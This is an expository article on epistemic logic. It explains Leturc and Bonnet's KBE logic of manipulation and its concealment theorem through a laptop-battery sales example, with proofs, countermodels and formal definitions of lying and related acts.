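# Concealment of contrary beliefs in epistemic logic and the detection of hidden influence

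## Knowledge, belief and deliberate action as logical operators

Epistemic logic studies the principles that operators for knowledge and belief ought to obey. K_i φ means "agent i knows that φ" and B_i φ means "agent i believes that φ", where φ is any statement. The modern field dates to work G. H. von Wright published in 1951 and Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Hintikka interpreted the operators in terms of possible worlds, and this interpretation is still the foundation of the field, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019). The operators can be nested, so the logic can also describe what one person takes another to know, which makes it well suited to studying deception. Leturc and Bonnet (2020), in *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations*, added two operators for action and used the resulting logic, KBE, to define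 manipulation. They also proved a theorem in KBE called "concealing contrary beliefs", or the concealment theorem for short.

For example, φ could be the claim that a laptop battery lasts ten hours, where an engineer has tested the battery. According to the theorem, if a seller deliberately makes a customer believe φ, the seller's actions also ensure that the customer does not believe that the engineer knows φ to be false. The same holds for anyone else who might know that φ is false, including the seller.

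With i for the seller (the persuader), j for the customer (the target) and k for the engineer (the third party), the theorem reads:

E^d_i B_j φ → E_i ¬B_j K_k ¬φ

The sign ¬ means "not" and the arrow means "if … then". E^d_i marks what the seller deliberately brings about, and E_i marks everything the seller's actions ensure, intended or not. The formula does not require φ to be false, so it covers honest sellers as well as liars.

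### Worlds, and what an agent can rule out

A possible world is one complete way things could be, as far as the question at hand goes. The battery case has four possible worlds, because worlds can differ in whether the battery lasts ten hours and in whether the engineer has tested it.

| World | Battery lasts ten hours (φ) | Engineer has tested it | What the engineer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | no | yes | that φ is false |
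| w2 | yes | yes | that φ is true |
| w3 | yes | no | neither |
| w4 | no | no | neither |

Suppose that w1 is the actual world, where the battery dies after six hours and the engineer knows that it falls short of ten. An accessibility relation links each world to the worlds that an agent in that world cannot rule out. The engineer's relation leads from w1 only to w1 and from w2 only to w2, because the test settles whether the battery lasts ten hours. From either w3 or w4, it leads to both, because an engineer who has run no test cannot tell them apart. An agent knows a statement at a world if the statement is true in every world that the agent's knowledge relation reaches from there. So K_k ¬φ is true at w1 and false at the other three worlds.

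Belief works the same way with a relation of its own, which leads to the worlds that fit what the agent believes. After the sales talk the customer is sure of the ten hours and has no opinion on whether anyone has tested the battery. Her belief relation therefore leads from every world to w2 and w3. At w1 this makes B_j φ true although φ is false there. Her relation does not lead from w1 back to w1, and that missing loop is how the model represents a mistake. (Her knowledge relation connects all four worlds. She knows nothing about the battery, only what she believes about it.)

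Nested attitudes need no additional rules. The formula B_j K_k ¬φ means that the customer believes that the engineer knows that the battery does not last ten hours. Evaluating it at w1 means following the customer's belief relation to w2 and w3, and then the engineer's knowledge relation from each. The knowledge relation leads from w2 to w2, and from w3 to w3 and w4. Since φ is true at w2 and w3, the engineer does not know ¬φ at either world. So B_j K_k ¬φ is false at w1, even though K_k ¬φ is true there. The formula's truth at w1 depends only on what the engineer knows at the worlds compatible with the customer's beliefs, and w1 is not one of them.

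The worlds w2 and w3 agree about the battery and differ only in the engineer. One of them would be redundant with a single agent, but a logic for several agents often needs such near-copies to track who knows what about whom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a different model.

### The principles KBE assumes

A list of accessible worlds does not yet make a theory of knowledge. The theory comes from restrictions on the relations, and each restriction corresponds to a principle. These are the ones that matter for the theorem and for the arguments around it (the sign ⊢ means "it is provable that"):

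| Principle | In symbols | In the battery case |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge is true (T) | K_i φ → φ | If the engineer knows that the battery falls short, it falls short. |
| Beliefs are consistent (D) | B_i φ → ¬B_i ¬φ | The customer does not believe both that it lasts ten hours and that it does not. |
| Closure under logical consequence | from ⊢ φ → ψ infer ⊢ B_i φ → B_i ψ, and the same for K_i | If she believes that it lasts ten hours, she believes that it lasts nine. |
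| Positive introspection (4) | K_i φ → K_i K_i φ, and B_i φ → B_i B_i φ | The engineer knows that he knows the result. |
| Negative introspection (5), for belief only | ¬B_i φ → B_i ¬B_i φ | If she does not believe that anyone has tested it, she believes that she has no such belief. |
| Knowledge implies belief | K_i φ → B_i φ | The engineer believes his own result. |

Axiom T separates knowledge from belief. It requires every world to be accessible from itself, and the customer's belief relation violates this requirement. Axiom D is weaker, requiring only that each world have at least one world accessible from it, so that every agent's beliefs are consistent.

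Closure is different because it holds in every standard possible-worlds model of belief, whatever restrictions the relations satisfy. If φ is true in all the worlds the customer considers, and ψ is true wherever φ is, then ψ is true in all those worlds too. As a result, the agents of the logic believe every consequence of what they believe, however remote, and know every theorem of logic, a problem philosophers call logical omniscience. Hintikka conceded in 1962 that this is not how people use the word "know", since a person "may fail to see that p entails q". Later authors, Hintikka among them, tried to solve the problem by letting agents consider "impossible" worlds that contain contradictions they have not noticed. KBE does not include impossible worlds. This matters less for the concealment theorem than it might seem, because the customer has to draw only one very short inference, from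 "the engineer knows it" to "it is so".

The introspection principles are more disputed than T or D. Timothy Williamson argues against positive introspection for knowledge that rests on slightly inexact observation. Negative introspection for knowledge is even more disputed, since it implies that whenever people do not know something, they know that they do not know it. KBE omits that principle and uses the system S4.2 for knowledge, which consists of T, positive introspection, closure and one further axiom, ¬K_i ¬K_i φ → K_i ¬K_i ¬φ. (If an agent cannot rule out that it knows φ, it knows that it does not know the opposite.) For belief it uses KD45, which has D in place of T and both kinds of introspection. *Reasoning about manipulation in multi-agent systems* (2022), the journal article on the same logic, explains that KBE uses S4.2 rather than the stronger and very common system S5 because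 it is meant to model human reasoners too, and humans do not always know that they do not know something.

Anyone interested in deception has a better reason to reject S5 as a logic of knowledge. Suppose the customer believes that she *knows* the battery lasts ten hours, but it doesn't, so she does not know it. Under S5 she would know that she does not know it, and since knowledge implies belief, she would also believe that she does not know it. She would then have contradictory beliefs, which D forbids. So under S5, together with D and the step from knowledge to belief, nobody can falsely believe that they know something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this result to Frans Voorbraak. Such a logic could not describe a customer whom a seller has deceived into believing that she knows something false.

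In KBE, agents also know what they believe (B_i φ → K_i B_i φ) and what they do not believe (¬B_i φ → K_i ¬B_i φ). KBE does not contain Wolfgang Lenzen's principle that whoever believes φ also believes that they know φ. The customer in the model above, for example, believes the ten-hour figure without believing that she knows it.

### Two operators for action

So far, the logic represents the customer's belief but does not connect it to the seller. Leturc and Bonnet wanted an operator for bringing something about, without specifying how. A persuader may lie, spread a rumour or use emotional blackmail, and a logic with a separate operator for each would make the definition of manipulation depend on a list of methods. Two older traditions describe action purely by its results.

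One logic of action is STIT, short for "sees to it that". It treats "agent i sees to it that" as an operator on statements, much like "agent i knows that". According to *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022), it started with a series of articles by Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu. Another is BIAT, short for "brings it about that". Troquard, in *Reasoning about coalitional agency and ability in the logics of "bringing-it-about"*, describes BIAT logics as a way to talk about the states of affairs an agent brings about while leaving out the means. *Non-normal modalities in variants of Linear Logic* (2015) lists four principles for the classical version. Whatever an agent brings about is the case. Nobody can bring about a tautology, a statement that logic alone makes true. Bringing about two things together amounts to bringing about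 their conjunction, and bringing about a statement amounts to bringing about any equivalent one.

STIT already had a notion of deliberate action. An outcome is usually counted as deliberate if the agent sees to it and it was not inevitable. *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (2007) builds this notion from a simpler STIT operator and an operator for necessity, and Emiliano Lorini and Giovanni Sartor used such a definition in their 2016 logic of social influence. Leturc and Bonnet object with a case of insurance fraud. A driver crashes a car on purpose to collect the insurance money, and somebody on the road dies in the crash. The crash was deliberate by this definition, because the driver saw to it and it was avoidable. But the driver's actions also led to the death, which was avoidable too, so the same definition implies that the driver deliberately killed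 someone, which Leturc and Bonnet deny.

Their second complaint is that an approach built on standard STIT cannot express an agent's knowledge of its own deliberate acts. This is less convincing, since other STIT theorists have added knowledge operators to their logics. The insurance case does not depend on that complaint, because the problem there is that the definition includes every avoidable side effect.

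KBE therefore uses two separate operators. E_i, taken from STIT, covers every consequence of what agent i does. It has its own accessibility relation and obeys the system S5, which gives it T (whatever an agent's actions ensure is true) and closure. By closure, if the seller's actions ensure that the customer believes in ten hours, they also ensure that she believes in nine. However, every agent also counts as ensuring whatever is provable in the logic, so E_i φ does not imply that the agent made any difference to φ.

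E^d_i comes from BIAT and covers only the effects the agent intended. Instead of an accessibility relation, it uses a neighbourhood function, which gives each world a list of sets of worlds. A statement is a deliberate effect of agent i at a world if the set of worlds where the statement is true is on that world's list. The driver's list contains the set of worlds where the car has crashed but need not contain the set where somebody has died, even if somebody has died in every world with a crash. However, the operator depends only on sets of worlds, so it could not distinguish the crash from the death if both were true in exactly the same worlds. To separate them, the model has to include, say, a world where the person dies without a crash.

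The axioms for E^d_i are few:

- E^d_i φ → E_i φ: whatever an agent deliberately brings about, its actions ensure.
- E^d_i φ ∧ E^d_i ψ → E^d_i (φ ∧ ψ): two deliberate effects make a deliberate combination.
- ¬E^d_i ⊤: nobody deliberately brings about a tautology (⊤).
- E^d_i φ → K_i E^d_i φ, and ¬E^d_i φ → K_i ¬E^d_i φ: agents know what they are deliberately doing and what they are not.

The combination axiom holds in only one direction. In Leturc and Bonnet's example, someone who deliberately eats a hazelnut cake does not deliberately eat the hazelnuts and deliberately eat the dough as separate actions. There is also a formal reason. If deliberate effects carried over to their logical consequences, a seller who deliberately did anything would deliberately bring about every tautology, because everything implies a tautology, and the third axiom rules that out.

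Together, the axioms make deliberate action in KBE demanding. If the seller deliberately makes the customer believe φ, he knows that he is doing so. Since whatever an agent deliberately brings about is true, he also knows that she believes φ. A sales pitch does not count as deliberately making her believe φ if it fails, or if it works but the seller is unsure whether it has. The language has no operator for time, so it describes the situation in which the customer holds the belief, not the conversation that led to it.

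Leturc and Bonnet prove that KBE is sound, meaning that every formula provable from the axioms is true in all the models they allow. Completeness is the converse, that every formula true in all those models is provable. Their 2020 paper only sketches a proof of completeness, citing lack of space, but the 2022 article states that it proves both properties. The concealment theorem needs only soundness, because its proof derives it directly from the axioms.

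## The theorem on concealing contrary beliefs and its proof

Leturc and Bonnet state the concealment theorem as the second of three parts of their Theorem 3.3 and sketch a proof by contradiction. The full derivation takes seven lines. The first four concern only the customer's beliefs and show that nobody with consistent beliefs can believe φ and also believe that someone knows φ to be false. The seller first appears in line 5.

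| Line | Formula | Reason | In the battery case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K_k ¬φ → ¬φ | T for K_k | If the engineer knows that the battery falls short of ten hours, it falls short. |
| 2 | B_j K_k ¬φ → B_j ¬φ | Closure of B_j, from line 1 | If the customer believes that the engineer knows this, she believes that it falls short. |
| 3 | B_j φ → ¬B_j ¬φ | D for B_j | If she believes in the ten hours, she does not also believe that it falls short. |
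| 4 | B_j φ → ¬B_j K_k ¬φ | Lines 2 and 3 | If she believes in the ten hours, she does not believe that the engineer knows otherwise. |
| 5 | E_i B_j φ → E_i ¬B_j K_k ¬φ | Closure of E_i, from line 4 | If the seller's actions ensure the first, they ensure the second. |
| 6 | E^d_i B_j φ → E_i B_j φ | Deliberate effects are effects | If he deliberately makes her believe in the ten hours, his actions ensure that she does. |
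| 7 | E^d_i B_j φ → E_i ¬B_j K_k ¬φ | Lines 5 and 6 | If he deliberately makes her believe in the ten hours, his actions ensure that she does not believe that the engineer knows otherwise. |

In their sketch, Leturc and Bonnet mention only T for the step that ends at line 4, but that step also needs closure and D, the assumptions a critic is most likely to attack.

The first part of Theorem 3.3 is ¬E^d_i ⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction. Nobody deliberately brings about a contradiction, because whatever an agent deliberately brings about is true.

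### Preventing a belief

The third part, which Leturc and Bonnet call "concealing knowledge", is about a persuader who prevents a belief instead of creating one:

E^d_i ¬B_j φ → E_i ¬B_j K_k φ

Suppose the seller now wants only to keep the customer from believing that the battery falls short of ten hours, not to convince her that it lasts that long. He changes the subject whenever she mentions battery life. Let φ still be the ten-hour claim, and let ψ be the statement that the battery falls short.

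| Line | Formula | Reason | In the battery case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K_k ψ → ψ | T for K_k | If the engineer knows that it falls short, it does. |
| 2 | B_j K_k ψ → B_j ψ | Closure of B_j, from line 1 | If she believes that he knows it, she believes it herself. |
| 3 | ¬B_j ψ → ¬B_j K_k ψ | Line 2, reversed | If she does not believe it, she does not believe that he knows it. |
| 4 | E_i ¬B_j ψ → E_i ¬B_j K_k ψ | Closure of E_i, from line 3 | If the seller's actions ensure the first, they ensure the second. |
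| 5 | E^d_i ¬B_j ψ → E_i ¬B_j ψ | Deliberate effects are effects | If he deliberately keeps her from believing it, his actions ensure that she does not. |
| 6 | E^d_i ¬B_j ψ → E_i ¬B_j K_k ψ | Lines 4 and 5 | If he deliberately keeps her from believing it, his actions ensure that she does not believe that the engineer knows it. |

This proof does not use D. Since ψ is ¬φ, it reaches the same conclusion as the concealment theorem, that the customer does not believe that the engineer knows φ to be false. Here the seller does not have to convince her of anything. Leturc and Bonnet add that the same method works for knowledge, so whoever deliberately keeps the customer from knowing something also ensures that she does not know that anyone else knows it.

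### The two corollaries

Leturc and Bonnet draw one corollary from each theorem:

E^d_i B_j φ → ¬E^d_i K_j K_k ¬φ

E^d_i ¬B_j φ → ¬E^d_i K_j K_k φ

According to the first, a seller who deliberately makes the customer believe the ten-hour claim is not also deliberately getting her to know that the engineer knows it is false. Suppose he were doing both. Whatever someone deliberately brings about is true, so she would believe φ and know that the engineer knows ¬φ. Knowledge implies belief, so she would also believe that the engineer knows ¬φ, but line 4 of the first proof rules out holding both beliefs.

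The second corollary covers the seller who changes the subject. If he deliberately keeps the customer from believing that the battery falls short, he is not also deliberately getting her to know that the engineer knows it. If she knew that, she would also believe that the engineer knows, and by line 2 of the second proof she would then believe that the battery falls short.

Both corollaries could be stronger. The same reasoning excludes deliberately making her *believe* that the engineer knows better, which is easier than making her know it. It also excludes this for every other agent, because the argument doesn't depend on one person doing both. If the seller has succeeded, then a consumer magazine has not succeeded in making her believe that the engineer knows the battery falls short. This shows only that both cannot have succeeded at once, not which of them will succeed.

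### A stronger form

The published theorem says that the customer lacks a certain belief. The same axioms give a belief that she has. By T, if the engineer knows that the battery falls short, it does, so if the battery lasts ten hours, the engineer does not know that it falls short:

φ → ¬K_k ¬φ

Closure of belief then gives B_j φ → B_j ¬K_k ¬φ, and the last three lines of the original proof carry over:

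E^d_i B_j φ → E_i B_j ¬K_k ¬φ

So the customer believes that the engineer does not know the opposite. The argument also works for all agents together. If φ is true, then no agent knows ¬φ, so by closure a customer who believes φ also believes that nobody, including the seller and herself, knows ¬φ.

The derivation does not use D. Only the step back to the published form uses D, because someone with consistent beliefs who believes that the engineer does not know ¬φ cannot also believe that the engineer knows ¬φ.

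The published form requires that the engineer fails to know ¬φ in *at least one* possible world that fits the customer's beliefs, while the positive form requires this in *every* such world. A customer who has no opinion about the battery and thinks the engineer may well have found a problem satisfies the published conclusion but not the positive one. Leturc and Bonnet introduce their theorem by saying that the target does not believe that a third party "can know the opposite". The positive form fits this wording better than their formula does, because it describes a customer who has ruled out that anyone knows the opposite.

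The theorem about preventing a belief has no such positive version. The customer the seller has merely distracted does not believe that the battery falls short, but she may still consider it possible that the engineer knows it does.

### Dropping the assumptions one at a time

The table shows which results survive when one assumption goes and the rest of KBE stays.

| Assumption dropped | Positive form | Concealment theorem | Concealing knowledge | First corollary | Second corollary |
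|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T for knowledge | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| D for belief | holds | fails | holds | fails | holds |
| Closure of belief | fails | fails | fails | holds | holds |
| Step from E^d_i to E_i | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |

Without T, the engineer could "know" something false. At w2, where the battery lasts ten hours, his knowledge relation could lead only to w1, where it falls short. A customer who considers only w2 possible would then believe φ and also believe that the engineer knows ¬φ, without contradiction. Belief has no axiom T, so the theorem does not extend to contrary belief. Strictly, the proof needs T only at the worlds the customer considers possible, so it depends on her assuming that whatever is known is true. Someone who uses "he knows" loosely, to mean that he is very sure, can believe the battery lasts ten hours and still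 say that the engineer "knows" it doesn't.

Without D, the customer's beliefs may be inconsistent. If they are, her belief relation in a possible-worlds model reaches no world, because no world fits them, and she counts as believing every statement. She therefore believes that the engineer does not know ¬φ, as the positive form requires, but the published form fails because she also believes that he does know it.

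The four worlds of the battery case show what goes wrong without closure of belief. We can replace the customer's belief relation with a list of sets of worlds, as KBE does for deliberate effects, and say that she believes a statement if the set of worlds where it is true is on her list. Suppose the list contains {w2, w3}, where the battery lasts ten hours; {w1}, the only world where the engineer knows that it falls short; and the set of all four worlds. She then believes φ and believes that the engineer knows ¬φ. Her beliefs still satisfy D, because the set of worlds where the battery falls short, {w1, w4}, is not on her list. She has not inferred ¬φ from her belief that the engineer knows it. The corollaries still hold because *knowledge* remains closed, so if she knew that the engineer knows ¬φ, she would know ¬φ and therefore believe it.

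Without the step from E^d_i to E_i, the facts about the customer's beliefs and line 5 still hold, so if the seller's actions ensure that she believes φ, they also ensure that she does not believe the engineer knows otherwise. But if he deliberately makes her believe φ, it no longer follows that his actions ensure this belief, or even that she has it. The classical BIAT operator would partly fix this, because whatever an agent brings about in that logic is true. It would then follow that the customer does not believe the engineer knows otherwise, but not that the seller's actions ensure this.

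None of these proofs uses the introspection principles, the extra axiom of S4.2, the rule for combining deliberate effects, or the assumption that agents know what they are deliberately doing. A critic who rejects positive introspection, as Williamson does, can therefore accept the concealment theorem.

The 2022 journal version, *Reasoning about manipulation in multi-agent systems*, gives no reason to expect a different result. It keeps S4.2, which includes axiom T, for knowledge. It also keeps the 2020 paper's rule that whatever is provable also holds under the operators for knowledge, belief and effects, but not under the one for deliberate effects. The abstract mentions a comparison with how other fields of computer science study manipulation, but no change to the axioms. The seven lines of the proof hold unchanged as long as D and the step from E^d_i to E_i remain.

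### Beliefs that clash unnoticed

The usual objection to closure is that people hold contradictory beliefs without noticing. Gutsche (2026), in *A Closure-Based Semantics for Inconsistency Tolerant Agents*, gives the example of a shopper who pays €10 a month for a subscription that halves every price. With the discount, the shopper spends €100 a year on purchases and concludes that the subscription saves money. The same purchases would have cost €200 without it, so the shopper pays €120 a year to save €100. The shopper's beliefs contradict each other, but only someone who does the calculation will notice.

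Similarly, the customer might read an article in spring saying that the engineer knows the battery lasts less than ten hours. In autumn, no longer thinking about the article, she might believe a seller who promises ten hours. If she still believes that the engineer knows otherwise, her beliefs are a counterexample to line 4.

Possible-worlds models cannot describe her accurately, because they would have her believing everything. Gutsche reports that the standard models, known as Kripke models, describe exactly those agents who believe every logical consequence of their beliefs.

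Logics of explicit and implicit belief avoid the problem by separating what agents hold from what follows from it. *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (Lorini, 2018) gives each agent a belief base, a set of statements that need not contain its own consequences. The agent explicitly believes the statements in the base and implicitly believes whatever follows from them together with the common ground, the information that all the agents share.

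Lorini's language has no operator for knowledge, but the proof uses only one property of knowledge, that whatever is known is true. We can therefore replace "the engineer knows ¬φ" with "the engineer explicitly believes ¬φ, and ¬φ is true". Most philosophers think knowledge requires more than true belief, but adding a further condition would not affect the argument.

With this substitution, the positive form holds for implicit belief. If the ten-hour claim is in the customer's base, it follows from her base that nobody knows the opposite. She need not explicitly believe this, and most customers have probably never considered what others know about a battery.

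The published form holds even for explicit belief in Lorini's consistent models. In these models, everything in an agent's base must be true together in at least one state of the world compatible with the common ground. The statements that the battery lasts ten hours and that the engineer correctly believes it does not cannot both be true in any state, so the customer's base cannot contain both, even if she never draws any inferences.

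That reply is too easy, because it assumes that the customer in the objection cannot exist. *Decision Procedures for Epistemic Logic Exploiting Belief Bases* (Lorini and Romero, 2019) treats the same requirement as optional, calling it global consistency and showing that it corresponds to axiom D. Without it, the customer's belief base can contain both statements. She then implicitly believes everything but explicitly believes only those two statements, and the published form fails for her explicit beliefs.

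Gutsche's own logic describes her better. It gives each agent a closure function, which specifies what that agent can derive from a given set of beliefs and may leave out logically valid steps. In Gutsche's example, Alice thinks a restaurant is cheap and that no restaurant is both cheap and expensive. She believes that Bob finds cheap whatever she finds cheap, and has learned from experience that she finds expensive whatever Bob calls cheap. Together, these beliefs imply that the restaurant is also expensive, which is a contradiction. Alice never notices it because she either translates her own judgements into Bob's terms or translates his into hers, but never does both in sequence.

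Whether the theorem covers the battery customer depends on whether she can infer "it falls short" from "the engineer knows that it falls short". Alice has to combine several beliefs to find her contradiction, but the customer needs only this one step, which is arguably part of understanding the word "know". Someone who said "the engineer knows it falls short, but it lasts ten hours" would seem to misunderstand the word.

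The objection from logical omniscience still has some force. Gutsche also considers agents who make an inference only when its premises and conclusion bear on the same question. A customer who thinks of the article when she wonders about the manufacturer's reputation, and of the sales pitch when she wonders which laptop to buy, may never consider the two together. The theorem does not apply to her, and the seller benefits from a gap in her reasoning that he did nothing to create.

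The published form is also more plausible than the positive form for people with limited powers of inference, although it is logically weaker. It requires only that the customer not believe something about the engineer, so a customer who has never heard of him satisfies it. The positive form, read as a claim about explicit belief, would require her to have an opinion about him.

### Concealment as a side effect

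The theorem's conclusion uses E_i, not E^d_i, although "concealing" suggests a seller who intends to hide something. A small model shows that the two operators differ.

The four worlds w1 to w4 are not enough, because the customer believes the ten-hour claim in all of them and nobody can deliberately bring about what is true in every world of the model. The model therefore also needs four copies, v1 to v4, in which the seller says nothing and the customer has no opinion about the battery. Her belief relation links each copy to all four copies. The seller's action relation links the four original worlds to one another and the four copies to one another, because his choice determines whether he gives the sales talk but not how the battery performs. In each of the original worlds, his list of deliberate effects has one entry, the set {w1, w2, w3, w4}. This is the set of worlds where she believes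 φ, so in those worlds he deliberately makes her believe it.

In all eight worlds, she does not believe that the engineer knows otherwise. After the sales talk she is sure of the ten hours, and without it she has no view. Because she lacks the belief in every world, its absence cannot be one of the seller's deliberate effects. His actions ensure the concealment in the sense of E_i, but he did not aim at it, and it would have been there even if he had kept quiet.

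By contrast, the sales talk did produce her positive belief that the engineer does not know otherwise, since she has it in w1 to w4 and lacks it in v1 to v4. This belief also counts as deliberate, because E^d_i depends only on sets of worlds and, in this model, she holds it in exactly the same worlds as her belief in the ten hours. The two coincide only because the model is so small. If we add a case in which she believes only that nobody has tested the battery, they no longer hold in the same worlds, and her belief about the engineer no longer counts as deliberate.

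A seller can conceal things on purpose. KBE can express this as E^d_i ¬B_j K_k ¬φ, but it has to be a separate assumption because it does not follow from his deliberately making her believe φ.

### Honest persuaders

The model also contains an honest sale. At w2 the battery lasts ten hours, and the engineer has tested it and knows this. The seller's deliberate effects and the customer's beliefs are the same at w2 as at w1, where the battery dies after six hours, and the theorem applies at both. The seller's own beliefs make no difference either.

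A history teacher who deliberately gets a pupil to believe that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066 therefore satisfies the theorem as well as any fraud does. The pupil ends up not believing that anyone knows the battle took place in some other year. (A teacher of logic would not work as an example. The agents of KBE already believe every tautology, so nobody can deliberately bring them to believe one.)

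The teacher has nothing to conceal. By T, if φ is true, nobody knows ¬φ, so the pupil correctly believes that nobody knows ¬φ. At w1, however, the engineer knows that the battery falls short, and the customer wrongly believes that he does not. The name "concealing contrary beliefs" therefore fits only when φ is false and somebody knows that it is false.

Leturc and Bonnet explain the theorem in terms of a persuader who knows the opposite of what he gets the target to believe. Their formula also covers a seller who sincerely but wrongly believes that the battery lasts ten hours, and one who has no idea how long it lasts. An observer who learns that the customer does not believe that anyone knows otherwise has therefore learned nothing about the seller's honesty.

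## Contrary belief and contrary knowledge

Leturc and Bonnet named their theorem "concealing contrary beliefs", but its formula concerns contrary knowledge. A formula that matched the name would have B_k where theirs has K_k:

E^d_i B_j φ → E_i ¬B_j B_k ¬φ

According to this formula, a seller who deliberately makes the customer believe the ten-hour claim also ensures that she does not believe that anyone *thinks* the claim false. The published proof does not carry over, because belief has no axiom T, and a countermodel shows that no other proof exists.

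### A customer who thinks the seller is wrong

Suppose the seller has used the laptop at home and is sure that the battery lasts less than ten hours. He needs the sale, so he shows the customer the manufacturer's test certificate, and it convinces her. His colleague has told her that the seller doesn't believe the ten-hour figure, but she assumes the seller is just pessimistic about batteries. She now believes that the battery lasts ten hours and that the seller believes it does not. Her beliefs are consistent, because she can think someone else is wrong without contradicting herself.

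The model below uses three worlds to describe this sale. It does not appear in Leturc and Bonnet's paper, so it needs checking against their conditions.

| World | φ | Seller's belief relation leads to | Customer's belief relation leads to | Seller's knowledge relation leads to | Customer's knowledge relation leads to | Seller's deliberate effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w (actual) | false | w | u | w | w, u | {w, u} |
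| u | true | w | u | w, u | u | {w, u} |
| z | false | z | z | z | z | none |

Each agent's action relation leads from every world only to itself, and the customer has no deliberate effects. Three formulas hold together at w:

- E^d_i B_j φ. The customer believes φ at w and u, because her belief relation leads from both to u, where φ is true. She does not believe it at z. The set {w, u} is on the seller's list, so he deliberately makes her believe φ.
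- B_i ¬φ. The seller's belief relation leads from w to w, where φ is false.
- B_j B_i ¬φ. The customer's belief relation leads from w to u, and the seller's leads from u to w, where φ is false.

The seller's actions can ensure only what is true, so they cannot ensure ¬B_j B_i ¬φ, which is false at w. The formula therefore fails when k is the seller, and also when k is the engineer if he has the same relations as the seller.

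The model meets the conditions on KBE. Each belief relation leads from every world to exactly one world, which leads to itself, so belief satisfies D and both kinds of introspection. The knowledge relations are reflexive and transitive, and their branches always meet again, as the extra axiom of S4.2 requires. Each agent's knowledge relation includes the agent's belief relation, and the agent has the same beliefs at any two worlds that the knowledge relation connects. The set {w, u} leaves out z, so it is not a tautology. It contains both worlds whose lists include it, and the seller's knowledge relation never connects worlds with different lists. KBE is sound, so it cannot prove a formula that fails in this model.

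The seller at w even *knows* that the battery falls short, because his knowledge relation leads only to w. The customer knows that he believes it, because he believes it at both w and u. But she does not believe that he knows it, so the concealment theorem still holds. The theorem guarantees only that she thinks he is mistaken.

The formula with B_k holds in one case, when k is the customer herself. If she believes φ, she believes that she believes it. She also believes that her beliefs are consistent, so she does not believe that she believes ¬φ.

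### Trust in the seller's judgement

The result returns if the customer trusts the seller's judgement, at least to the extent of believing that the battery falls short if he thinks it does:

B_j (B_i ¬φ → ¬φ)

Suppose she has this trust, believes φ, and also believes that the seller believes ¬φ. By closure she would then believe ¬φ, which D forbids. Hence:

B_j φ ∧ B_j (B_i ¬φ → ¬φ) → ¬B_j B_i ¬φ

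Trust does the work here that T does for knowledge. But T is an axiom, so every agent believes in every world that whatever the engineer knows is true. Trust is a fact about one customer and one seller, and it can hold in one world and fail in another. This affects the step to the seller's actions, where closure of E_i gives:

E_i B_j φ ∧ E_i B_j (B_i ¬φ → ¬φ) → E_i ¬B_j B_i ¬φ

The customer must therefore trust him in every world that his action relation reaches, not only in the actual one. Suppose the colleague happens to be off sick, so she never hears about the seller's doubts and assumes that he agrees with the certificate. In fact she does not believe that he disbelieves the figure. If the certificate would have convinced her even with the colleague there, and nothing the seller did kept the colleague away, then his actions did not ensure her ignorance of his doubts. He was lucky. (The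 three-world model cannot show this difference, because its action relations lead nowhere else and every truth counts as an effect of what the seller does.)

The condition requires a customer to trust a seller's belief only when it is unfavorable to his goods. She may think that sellers overrate what they sell, and so give little weight to his belief that a battery is good. She may still think that if he believes the battery falls short, it must. She then meets the condition, although she hardly trusts him in the ordinary sense.

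However, the arrow in the condition is the ordinary "if … then" of logic, which is true whenever its first part is false. For a customer who already believes φ, the condition therefore amounts to believing that the seller does not believe ¬φ. This is the positive form of the result that the condition should explain. KBE cannot distinguish a customer who would defer to the seller from one who merely assumes that they agree.

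Deference in a stronger sense, defined with an operator for conditional belief, can explain why the customer takes the seller to have no contrary belief. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch, 2011) describes such an operator for models that rank worlds by plausibility. An agent believes ψ on the condition χ if ψ is true in the most plausible worlds where χ is true. Suppose the customer believes φ but would believe ¬φ on the condition that the seller believes ¬φ. Then he does not believe ¬φ in any of the worlds she finds most plausible. If he did in one of them, that world would also be among the most plausible worlds where he believes ¬φ, so φ would be false there. But φ is true in all the worlds she finds most plausible, because she believes φ.

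Other logicians have separated trust in a speaker's judgement from trust in his sincerity. Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, report a definition by Liau, who calls the ideal form "cautious trust". With U_i ψ for "i utters ψ", the customer has cautious trust in the seller about ψ if:

B_j ((U_i ψ → B_i ψ) ∧ (B_i ψ → ψ))

The first half is trust in his honesty and the second is trust in his capability. If ψ is the statement that the battery falls short, the second half is the trust condition above.

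The same conclusion follows if the customer believes that the seller is honest. Suppose she hears him make the ten-hour claim and believes that he says only what he believes. She then concludes that he believes the claim. Since she also takes his beliefs to be consistent, she does not believe that he believes the opposite. She need not believe the claim herself or think him a good judge of batteries. Liau considered cautious trust too strict for general use and based his own logic on a weaker, undefined operator.

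Chow (2020), in *Extending Dynamic Epistemic Logic to Express Misinformation*, counts trust as one of three components of deception, along with intention and misinformation. The customer in the countermodel complicates this because she ends up with a false belief that the seller meant her to have, even though she does not trust him on the matter at all and trusts the certificate instead.

### Lies, bullshit, withholding and half-truths

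When the seller lies, he holds the contrary belief himself. Sakama and colleagues define lying and related concepts in a logic called BIC, which has the same principles for belief as KBE but no operators for knowledge or for the effects of actions. It instead has C_ij φ, which means that i communicates φ to j, and I_i φ, which means that i intends φ. The table gives Sakama and colleagues' definitions in the notation used so far, with σ for some other statement that the seller believes.

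| Act | Definition | Hiding the seller's belief that ¬φ |
|---|---|---|
| Lie about truth | C_ij φ ∧ B_i ¬φ ∧ I_i B_j φ | neither intended nor derived |
| Lie about truthfulness | C_ij φ ∧ B_i ¬φ ∧ I_i B_j B_i φ | intended |
| Bullshit | C_ij φ ∧ ¬B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i ¬φ | no such belief to hide |
| Withholding ¬φ | ¬C_ij ¬φ ∧ B_i ¬φ ∧ I_i ¬B_j ¬φ | neither intended nor derived |
| Half-truth σ to suggest φ | C_ij σ ∧ B_i σ ∧ I_i B_j σ ∧ B_i ¬φ ∧ ¬C_ij ¬φ ∧ I_i B_j φ, with two further conditions on what the seller expects | neither intended nor derived |
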